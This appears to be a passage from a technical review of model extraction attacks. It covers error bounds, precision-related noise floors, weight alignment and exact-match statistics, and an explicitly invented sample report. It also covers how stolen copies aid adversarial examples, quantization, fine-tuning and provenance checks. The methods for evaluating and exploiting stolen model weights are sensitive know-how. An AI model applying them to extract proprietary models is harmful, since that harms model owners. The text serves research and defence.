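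An upper bound on the error is easier to get. Carlini and colleagues align the copy's weights with the target's and follow the error through the layers. Let A and b be the weights and biases of one target layer, and Ã and b̃ those of the aligned copy. If the layer's correct input is h and the copy's input is at most e away from it, then the output error is at most

‖Ã‖·e + ‖Ã − A‖·‖h‖ + ‖b̃ − b‖

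where ‖Ã‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. The first term carries forward earlier errors, the second comes from wrong weights and the third from wrong biases. ReLU cannot increase the distance between two vectors, so the result is also a bound on the error entering the next layer.

The formula printed in the paper, ‖Ã − A‖·e + ‖b̃ − b‖, appears to be wrong. Both networks receive the same input, so e starts at zero, and a copy with correct biases but wrong weights in the first layer would get a first-layer bound of zero. The mistake may be only in the text, because the published bounds are all larger than the sampled errors, as valid bounds should be.

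For example, an input with 784 coordinates between 0 and 1 has a length of at most 28. If ‖Ã − A‖ is 10⁻⁸ and the biases are off by 10⁻⁹, the first layer's error is at most 2.81 × 10⁻⁷. A perfectly recovered second layer with ‖Ã‖ = 3 could triple that error.

These bounds can be pessimistic because they assume that the errors point in the worst direction at every layer. Carlini and colleagues report a bound about 3 times the largest sampled error for the 784-128-1 network and about 300 times for their 40-20-10-10-1 network. For each network, the true maximum error lies between the largest sampled error and the bound.

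Their other method, mixed-integer linear programming, searches for the worst input directly. For each hidden unit with input z and output y, it uses a variable s that must be 0 or 1, together with

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ z + L(1 − s), y ≤ L·s

where L is larger than any value |z| can take. If s = 1 these conditions force y = z, and if s = 0 they force y = 0, so together they describe a ReLU exactly. A solver then looks for the input that maximises the difference between the two networks.

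The number of on-off patterns doubles with every hidden unit. An 80-40-20-1 target and its copy together have 120 hidden units and so about 10³⁶ patterns. A solver can discard most of these in groups, but their number still limits the method to small networks. Even for small networks, the solver's tolerance was 10⁻¹⁰, no better than many of the layer-by-layer bounds.

For a language model with billions of weights, neither method is practical, which leaves only sampling.

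### How much does the target differ from itself?

Two runs of the same model can give different outputs, so even a copy with identical stored weights may appear to have errors. An experimenter can measure this noise floor by comparing the target model's own outputs under different conditions.

One cause is batching. Language-model services process several users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which the software adds up long sums, so rounding gives slightly different results. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab identified this as a main reason model services appear nondeterministic to users. Different GPUs, drivers and library versions can have similar effects. Some systems use specially written routines to give bit-identical outputs whatever the batch.

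*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model ran in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The models used greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring next token and should in principle give the same text every time.

When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered a set of mathematics problems, over 90% of its answers differed between configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. When Yuan and colleagues kept the weights in BF16 but did the arithmetic in FP32, fewer than 3.4% differed. The noise floor therefore depended mainly on the arithmetic format and hardly at all on the storage format.

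Repeating a run on one machine can make the floor look too low. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports bit-identical outputs from repeated runs within each format. But switching the same model between BF16 and FP16 on the same hardware changed the output for 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and task.

The outputs changed where the two highest scores were nearly tied. In a test of TinyLlama on 100 prompts, 59 outputs differed. Where they first diverged, the median gap between those scores was about 0.00001, and in 30 cases the scores were exactly tied in BF16. For prompts whose outputs agreed, the median gap was 5.9.

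Comparing whole generated texts is a poor way to test a copy against its target, because one changed token affects everything after it. If each token had an independent 0.3% chance of changing, 59% of 300-token texts would differ somewhere. The differences may also be harmless. On a set of programming problems, Du and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote identical text in both formats only 26.2% of the time, but the programs had the same test result 97.6% of the time. Comparing next-token scores after the same preceding text prevents earlier changes from affecting later comparisons.

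In Wu and Xu's BF16 experiment, switching attention implementations changed the top token on 8.0% of prompts. If a copy of that model agreed with the target on 93% of prompts, differences in arithmetic could therefore explain every disagreement. The test could not detect errors in the copy's weights at that level of agreement, so the result would not show that the copy is exact.

A second control is to run the target's own weights on the copy's software, which gives the score a storage-exact copy would get. This control matters most when the two systems use different arithmetic, for instance when the copy runs in FP64 and the target in BF16.

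Shi and Fu report neither control for their BF16 Qwen run, but a rough estimate is possible. Rounding an output vector to BF16 changes it by about 0.17% of its length. Rounding inside the block adds to this, but probably not nearly enough to explain the copy's median error of 4.6%.

### Aligning the weights

A comparison of weights should undo the network's symmetries and nothing else.

The first step is to pair each recovered hidden unit with a stored one. Shi and Fu scale every gate row to length 1, pair the recovered and stored rows with the highest cosine similarity, and repeat with the remaining rows. This greedy method can pair the wrong rows when several are similar.

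| Cosine | Stored unit 1 | Stored unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered unit A | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Recovered unit B | 0.97 | 0.10 |

The greedy method pairs A with 1, which leaves B with 2 and a cosine of 0.10. Pairing A with 2 and B with 1 gives cosines of 0.98 and 0.97. Standard assignment algorithms, such as the Hungarian algorithm, find the pairing with the highest total cosine. The choice of method probably makes little difference for Qwen, because most of its gate directions are far apart.

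Pairing every unit also pairs units that have no true match. Two unrelated directions in 192 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.07, so the worst pair in the BF16 Qwen run, at about 0.05, is no more similar than unrelated directions would typically be. An evaluation should set a minimum cosine in advance and report units below it as unmatched, but still count their entries as wrong in the match rate.

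The next step is to match the recovered signs and scales to the stored ones. Suppose a GLU unit has a stored value row (0.02, −0.03) and output weight 1, and the attack returns (−0.04, 0.06) and −0.5. Multiplying the recovered row by −0.5 and the output weight by −2 makes all three entries match. The same factor must apply to the whole row, and its inverse to the whole output column, because choosing a separate factor for each entry would make any two matrices match.

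The sign of a SiLU unit's gate row is not arbitrary, so a reversed gate is an error. Shi and Fu ignore this sign when pairing units, so that they can still match a unit whose gate is reversed, and then report separately how many gates have the correct sign.

Carlini and colleagues take each unit's scale factor from the target's weights. This makes their test easier than Shi and Fu's, which undoes only sign flips and scaling by powers of two. An attacker who has the right weights up to an arbitrary factor must still find that factor.

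Rounding to the storage format comes last, because most rescalings would turn rounded weights into values the format can't represent. In a deeper network, aligning each layer also reorders and rescales the next layer's incoming weights, so the procedure has to run from the first layer to the last.

### Counting matches

The basic storage measure is the share of entries that match exactly. The share within one unit in the last place (ULP) shows how many of the others were close. This second measure is useful for comparing attacks on the same format but misleading between formats, because the size of a ULP depends on the format. In a weight near 0.02, an error of 0.00002 is about 0.16 ULPs in BF16, 1.3 in FP16 and 10,700 in FP32.

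| Format | Error in ULP | Result after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.16 | exact |
| FP16 | 1.3 | 1 ULP away |
| FP32 | about 10,700 | about 10,700 ULP away |

The relative error is 0.1% in each case, so a report that covers several formats should give relative errors before rounding as well.

ULP counts can also be large for tiny differences near zero. If a stored BF16 weight is zero and the estimate is 10⁻¹², the two are about 11,100 representable numbers apart, although the difference would almost never affect the output.

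Leaving out small entries can raise a match rate considerably. In the earlier example of Gaussian BF16 weights with standard deviation 0.02 and errors of 10⁻⁵, the largest weight in a row of 1,024 is typically about 0.068.

| Entries counted | Share of all weights | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 88% |
| At least 5% of the row's largest | 87% | 97% |
| At least 20% of the row's largest | 50% | 99.97% |

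The estimates are the same in all three rows. Filtering out small weights can be reasonable if they matter little to the question, but the rate for all entries should appear beside the filtered rate. A breakdown by binade would be even better because it shows where the matches stop.

Medians can hide failed units. Suppose an attack recovers 3,041 of a block's 3,072 units perfectly and returns unrelated rows and columns for the other 31. The median cosine is 1, and 99% of the entries match. But the output lacks 31 correct contributions and includes 31 wrong ones. If all units contribute equally and independently, the typical output error is √(62/3,072), or 14%. Reporting the number of unmatched units and the lowest cosines would reveal the problem.

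### Matches by luck

Some entries match even if the copy has nothing to do with the target. Two independent weights drawn from the same Gaussian distribution round to the same BF16 number about 0.09% of the time. The probability is the sum, over all representable numbers, of the squared chance of landing on each one. For closely spaced numbers, this is roughly

∫ p(x)² · gap(x) dx

where p is the density of the weights and gap(x) is the distance between neighbouring BF16 numbers at x. The gap averages about 0.56% of x, and the integral comes to 0.0056/2π, or 0.0009.

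| Format | Chance that unrelated weights match | Expected matches in a million entries |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.09% | about 900 |
| FP16 | 0.011% | about 110 |
| FP32 | 0.0000014% | about 0.01 |

In a Qwen3-0.6B block with 9.4 million weights, an unrelated matrix would therefore have about 8,500 exact BF16 matches. Sparse networks have a much higher baseline. If 90% of the stored weights are zero, an all-zero copy matches 90% of the weights.

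Estimates that are roughly right but too inaccurate to round correctly, like many in the BF16 Qwen copy, can also match by chance. If the error has a standard deviation of ten gaps, about 4% of the entries still match. The copy's match rate of 2.19% is about 24 times the rate for unrelated weights. This shows that the copy contains information about the weights, but not that the attack determined any one of them.

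Two controls help interpret a match rate. Comparing each recovered unit with a stored unit that does not correspond to it gives the rate for unrelated weights. Adding random errors of the measured size to the stored weights, then rounding, gives the rate to expect from that level of accuracy. If the real rate is far below the second control's rate, the errors are probably concentrated in certain units or weights.

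### What extraction papers report

Extraction papers have measured these things in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare.

| Work | Outputs | Weights | Counts exact matches? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | Label agreement on 10,000 test images | Average precision of the first weight matrix | No |
| Carlini and colleagues | Largest error on a billion random inputs, and a worst-case bound | Largest error in any weight | No |
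| September 2026 label-only attack | Label agreement on 100,000 random inputs | Largest error after scaling each row to length 1 | No |
| Shi and Fu | Median error, with different percentiles for different targets | Direction of gate rows, and ULP rates for some targets | For some targets |

Jagielski and colleagues could not compare their label agreement with that of an earlier electromagnetic attack, because Batina and colleagues had reported only that their copy was about as accurate as the original. Two classifiers can each be right 95% of the time and disagree on up to 10% of inputs if they make different mistakes.

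Papers also often state a stricter goal than they test. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* defines the goal as a copy that gives the same output for every input, which testing a sample of inputs cannot confirm.

Carlini and colleagues give the most informative account of the functional error, since they report both a sampled maximum and an upper bound. They also report the largest weight error, which, unlike an average, limits the error in any single entry. But you can't tell from it how many weights would round correctly in a given format. Shi and Fu come closest to measuring that, but their figures are hard to compare even with one another because they count all entries for Qwen and Llama and only the larger ones for Gemma.

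### A checklist and an example

A report on an extraction should:

1. Identify the reference file and its revision, and give the formats used for storage, arithmetic and returned outputs.
2. State what the attacker knew, which part of the network the attack covered, and how many queries it used.
3. Describe the test inputs, and give the median, 90th percentile, 99th percentile and maximum output error. For classifiers, add label agreement and a baseline.
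4. Say whether the maximum comes from sampling or from a worst-case bound.
5. Compare the target with itself on different software, hardware and batch sizes.
6. List the symmetries that the alignment removed, and say whether it used the target's weights to choose any scales.
7. Give the exact-match rate for all entries, the rates within one and two ULP, the relative error before rounding, and the number of unmatched units.
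8. Compare the match rate with the rate expected by chance, and repeat the attack with several random seeds.

The following report is invented. It describes an attack on one complete GLU block with 1,024 inputs, 3,072 hidden units and 1,024 outputs.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Reference | Published weight file, fixed revision, one block |
| Formats | BF16 storage, FP64 arithmetic, FP64 outputs |
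| Attacker's knowledge | Block dimensions, activation function and storage format |
| Queries | 30 million, with direct access to the block |
| Test inputs | 100,000 new Gaussian vectors |
| Relative output error before rounding | Median 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, 90th percentile 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, 99th percentile 2.0 × 10⁻⁷, maximum 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Target compared with itself | Median 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ between two FP64 implementations |
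| Symmetries removed | Order of units, joint signs and powers of two in value rows and output columns |
| Other scales | Chosen by the attack without the target's weights |
| Median relative weight error before rounding | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Unmatched units | 0 of 3,072, with a lowest gate cosine above 0.999999 |
| Exact matches | 9,437,011 of 9,437,184 entries |
| Mismatches | 115 entries off by one ULP, 20 by two and 38 by more, all in weights smaller than 0.000005 |
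| Expected by chance | About 8,500 exact matches |
| Repeats | Five seeds, with 160 to 190 mismatches each |

These results support different answers to three questions.

| Claim | Answer |
|---|---|
| Functionally equivalent within ε | Yes for a relative ε of 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ on this input distribution, with at most about 0.003% of inputs above it at 95% confidence. There is no worst-case bound. |
| Exact up to the named symmetries | No, because 173 entries differ after alignment and rounding. |
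| Bit-identical file | No. Besides the 173 wrong entries, the attack did not determine the stored order of the units, their joint signs or their powers of two. |

If a later run corrected the 173 entries, the second answer would become yes, but the third would still be no. To make the third yes, the attacker would also need the stored order, signs and scales, including the sign bit of every zero. A checksum of the weight data could then confirm the match. It couldn't measure progress before then, because one wrong bit changes the checksum as much as nine million wrong weights do.

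## When does it matter that a copy is equivalent but not exact?

The hypothetical copy at the end of the previous section got 173 of its 9.4 million weights wrong. Whether that matters depends on what the copy is for. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish attackers motivated by theft, who want the model without the cost of developing it, from those motivated by reconnaissance, who study a copy to prepare an attack on the original or to learn about its training data.

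### Running and studying the copy

A thief who only wants to run the model needs a copy that is accurate on the task, and may even prefer one that corrects some of the target's mistakes. The simulated physical attacks produced copies as accurate as the target without recovering every weight, so this thief doesn't need an exact copy.

Reconnaissance usually requires a closer copy. In membership inference, for example, an attacker uses a model's confidence scores to guess whether its training data included a particular record. A copy that reproduces only the target's labels is therefore a poor substitute.

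An attacker may also want to inspect the hidden units, for instance to find out whether a network trained to estimate age from photographs also encodes gender. Jagielski and colleagues say that a functionally equivalent copy makes such inspection possible, but equivalence alone does not guarantee that the hidden units match. The two networks built from max(0, x − 1) and max(0, 1 − x) had the same output for every input, but at x = 3 the first network's hidden units output 2 and 1, while the second's both output 0. The attacker therefore needs a copy whose hidden units match the target's, except possibly in order and scale, since a classifier trained on the units can adapt to either.

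Adversarial examples are inputs with small changes that make a model give the wrong answer. An attacker can compute the changes on a copy and then try them on the target. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes high fidelity as especially valuable for such follow-up attacks.

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* also tests whether an exact copy helps an attacker make adversarial images. The researchers computed these images on an exact replica of their eight-layer image classifier, on the inexact copies from their simulated attack, and on a separate network trained on CIFAR-10. They changed each pixel by at most 5/255 of its range. Once the attack had enough traces for its copies to match the target's accuracy, images from those copies fooled the target as often as images from the exact replica, while images from the separate network fooled it less often. The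 simulated measurements had no noise, so the experiment doesn't show how easy it is to obtain an inexact copy.

Even a partly recovered network can be useful. The same researchers kept the layers they had recovered, reset the others and trained the network on labelled images. The more layers they had recovered, the fewer images they needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the target's accuracy, and the more often adversarial images transferred.

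High label agreement does not guarantee that attacks transfer, though. Moshruba and Parsa (2026), in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, trained copies of two MNIST classifiers using only the targets' labels and at most 102,400 queries. The targets were an ordinary network and a spiking network, which converts each image into random pulses and can therefore return different labels for the same image.

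| Target | How the attacker chose queries | Label agreement on test images | Attacks that changed the target's label | Attacks that produced the attacker's chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | One step per image (Papernot) | 96.1% | 52.7% | 11.4% |
| Ordinary | Eleven steps towards a random class (T-RND I-FGSM) | 98.4% | 71.2% | 50.3% |
| Spiking | Papernot, one query per image | 90.3% | 24.5% | 1.9% |
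| Spiking | Papernot, majority of five queries | 90.2% | 63.6% | 12.0% |

For the ordinary target, the second method raised label agreement by only 2.3 percentage points over the first, but it more than quadrupled the success rate of attacks aimed at a chosen label. It probably did better because its queries resembled the later attacks, with both using eleven steps and the same limit on pixel changes. This fits Jagielski and colleagues' point that an attacker who wants adversarial examples should care about agreement on altered inputs, not only on natural ones.

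Repeating each query to the spiking target removed much of the noise from the labels used to train the copy. Agreement on test images stayed the same, but success with chosen labels rose about sixfold. Some of the changed labels in the fourth column may come from random variation in the spiking target's answers. In all these cases the attacker needs a better functional copy, and there is no evidence that matching the stored bits would help further.

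### Rounding the copy to fewer bits

Two networks that behave identically can behave very differently after conversion to a low-bit format. Nagel, van Baalen and colleagues (2019) gave an early demonstration in *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction*. They converted the weights and internal values of MobileNetV2, an image classifier small enough for phones, from FP32 to 8-bit integers.

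| Version of MobileNetV2 | Accuracy in FP32 | Accuracy in 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Before rescaling | 71.70% | 0.11% |
| After rescaling | 71.70% | 69.91% |

The rescaling applies the ReLU symmetry to one channel at a time. It helps because all the weights in a matrix shared one 8-bit scale. If the weights entering one unit run from −128 to 128 and those entering another run from −0.5 to 0.5, the 8-bit values are about 1 apart, so every weight entering the second unit rounds to zero.

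Let r₁ be the largest absolute weight entering a unit and r₂ the largest leaving it. Nagel and colleagues divide the incoming weights by

s = √(r₁ / r₂)

and multiply the outgoing weights by s, so that both maxima become √(r₁r₂). If the first unit has r₁ = 128 and r₂ = 0.5, then s = 16 and both maxima become 8. If the second has r₁ = 0.5 and r₂ = 128, then s = 1/16 and both again become 8. The 8-bit values are now about 0.06 apart, which is fine enough for both units.

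MobileNetV2 originally used ReLU6, which caps values at 6. Rescaling moves that cap, so Nagel and colleagues first replaced it with ordinary ReLU, which reduced FP32 accuracy by 0.02 percentage points. They also tried giving each channel its own 8-bit scale, which reached 70.65% accuracy without rescaling, so the accuracy loss depends on the conversion method as well as on the weights.

A thief can apply the same equalisation to a copy with badly chosen scales. In a network with one hidden layer, this removes the effect of the unknown scale c. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c multiplies s by c, so the equalised weights are the same for any c.

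Language models have a larger symmetry of this kind. The change of basis that left the final projection ambiguous can be applied throughout the model if it is a rotation. *ConQuR* (2026) explains how this works in transformers, the usual architecture for language models. Many transformers normalise the length of the hidden vector before each block and then multiply its entries by learned scales. Once those scales are folded into the next matrix, the rotation can be absorbed exactly into the matrices that read from or write to the hidden vector. A rotation preserves the vector's length, so it is compatible with the normalisation that ruled out many other changes of basis.

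A rotation of a hidden vector with 1,024 entries has 523,776 free parameters. Someone extracting a complete model would therefore face an ambiguity that Shi and Fu avoid by choosing the coordinates of an isolated block's input.

Rotations help with low-bit conversion by spreading out the few entries of the hidden vector that can be far larger than the rest. If one of 4,096 entries is 100 and the others are zero, a suitable rotation produces 4,096 entries of size 1.56. *ThinQuant* (Makni, Lucas and Mazumder, 2026) compares several ways of choosing the rotations for LLaMA-3-70B, with the weights, internal values and attention cache converted to 4 bits. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

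| Version of LLaMA-3-70B | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Average accuracy on nine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 2.86 | 72.70% |
| 4-bit, DartQuant rotations | 7.55 | 58.64% |
| 4-bit, ThinQuant rotations | 5.63 | 65.83% |
| 4-bit, SpinQuant rotations | 5.05 | 67.87% |

In exact arithmetic, these rotated models all compute the same function before conversion, but afterwards their average accuracies differ by up to nine percentage points. Fixed random rotations gave a perplexity of 6.04, which is better than the DartQuant rotations gave.

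Someone who holds an equivalent copy can choose new rotations too. ThinQuant took just under 12 minutes on one GPU for this model. The stored weights matter only to someone who wants to reproduce the 4-bit version that the target's owner serves. Applying the owner's conversion procedure to an exact copy would produce the same 4-bit weights, but applying it to a rotated copy would probably produce different weights and different mistakes.

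### Training the copy further

Rescaled networks also respond differently to training. For example, suppose a single ReLU unit computes a·max(0, wx), with w = 1 and a = 1 in the target and w = 4 and a = 0.25 in the copy. Both output 1 for x = 1, and we want to train them to output 2.

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. With half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1, one step adds 0.1a to w and 0.1w to a.

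| | Target | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| w and a before the step | 1 and 1 | 4 and 0.25 |
| Change in w and a | +0.1 and +0.1 | +0.025 and +0.4 |
| w and a after the step | 1.1 and 1.1 | 4.025 and 0.65 |
| New output for x = 1 | 1.21 | 2.62 |

The target moves about a fifth of the way to 2, while the copy overshoots it. The copy's small outgoing weight changes a lot because the incoming weight that multiplies it is large.

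A smaller learning rate prevents the overshoot but does not remove the difference. In the limit of very small steps, w² − a² stays constant during training, at 0 for the target and about 15.9 for the copy, so their weights can never become equal. With only one unit, both still end up computing 2x for positive inputs. In a network with many units, the units with very uneven scales change fastest, so the trained networks will generally compute different functions.

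Some other symmetries are harmless here. Reordering the units reorders their updates in the same way, and flipping the signs of a GLU unit's value row and output column flips the signs of their updates. Plain gradient descent also preserves a rotation, but Adam, a common training method that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, generally does not.

A thief who wants to adapt the model to a new task can equalise the scales before training. Shi and Fu do something similar during their attack. Before adding more input coordinates, they rescale each value row and its output column to the same length, because an uneven split can make the next optimisation step numerically difficult.

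The order and scale of the stored weights matter when an attacker wants to apply the target's updates to the copy. Suppose the target's owner publishes an update that adds 0.1 to both weights. The updated target outputs 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, but adding the same numbers to the copy gives 4.1 × 0.35 = 1.435. An attacker who knows how the copy's weights align with the target's could convert the update first. A few wrong weights would usually do little harm, so reusing updates depends more on alignment than on recovering every weight exactly.

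### Recognising a copied model

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of bits, called a hash, which is 256 bits long in the common SHA-256 standard. Two different files practically never have the same hash, so matching hashes show that two files are identical.

Different hashes are weak evidence that a model wasn't copied, because a thief can change a file's hash in seconds without harming the model. For example, flipping the signs of one value row and its output column in a Qwen3-0.6B block changes up to 2,048 sign bits, which gives the file an unrelated hash but leaves the outputs the same. Storing the same BF16 values as FP32 numbers also changes the hash.

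An investigator could put the weights into a standard form before hashing them, for example by sorting the units and fixing their signs and powers of two. This would catch simple disguises, but the comparison would still fail if one weight were wrong, or if the thief had multiplied a row by 3 and rounded the result.

Comparing behaviour still works after such changes. The investigator can query both models with inputs on which separately trained models tend to disagree, then check whether the two agree more often than separately trained models do. If a model's answers vary randomly, that limits how often any copy can match them. Moshruba and Parsa sent each input to the spiking network 25 times and estimated that no copy could agree with a single answer on more than 63.6% of random MNIST-sized images. One copy agreed on 37.8%, about 60% of the estimated maximum.

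Some owners also watermark a model by training it to give unusual answers to secret inputs. A functionally equivalent copy reproduces those answers, but a copy that has high fidelity only on ordinary data may not.

Aligned weights can provide stronger evidence of origin, even when many are wrong. In Shi and Fu's partial Llama recovery, 81.1% of the entries matched exactly, about 900 times the rate expected for unrelated Gaussian weights in BF16. If a thief has rotated the hidden vector, individual entries no longer match, but the dot product of any two rows that rotate together stays the same. An investigator can fold in the normalisation scales and compare those dot products instead.

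Matching weights do not show how someone obtained them, because both models may have started from the same public model. The order of the hidden units can help narrow down the source. A block with 3,072 hidden units has about 10⁹³⁸¹ possible orders, and ordinary queries do not reveal which one the original model uses. A suspect model with exactly the same order probably came from a file containing the weights, or from a physical attack that observed the order of the computation.

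### Is exactness a meaningful security goal?

On one view, only functional equivalence matters for security, since outputs alone cannot identify the stored weights of many networks. Someone with an equivalent copy can run the model, search for adversarial examples, choose new scales for low-bit conversion and continue training. The owner would therefore lose most of the model's value even if some of the copied weights differed from the originals.

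The evidence on adversarial examples supports this view, as does the ease of undoing an awkward scale or rotation. The exceptions are narrower: reproducing the owner's 4-bit version, applying the owner's weight updates and proving where a model came from. Reproducing the 4-bit version may need exact weights, but the other two can work despite some errors.

Exactness is worth testing mainly because it is easier to check than functional equivalence. Comparing two aligned weight files takes one pass through the entries and gives a definite answer, but no known efficient test for functional equivalence works for every network. If every entry matches after alignment, the two networks compute the same function on all inputs, apart from differences caused by rounding and software. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* lists parameter similarity separately from fidelity.

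The two positions are compatible if failing an exactness test means only that the attack did not recover the exact file. A failed test is weak evidence about risk, because the remaining errors may barely change the outputs. Only someone with the target's weights can run the test, so it is useful to a researcher validating an attack or an owner investigating a suspected copy. The attacker has to judge success from outputs alone.
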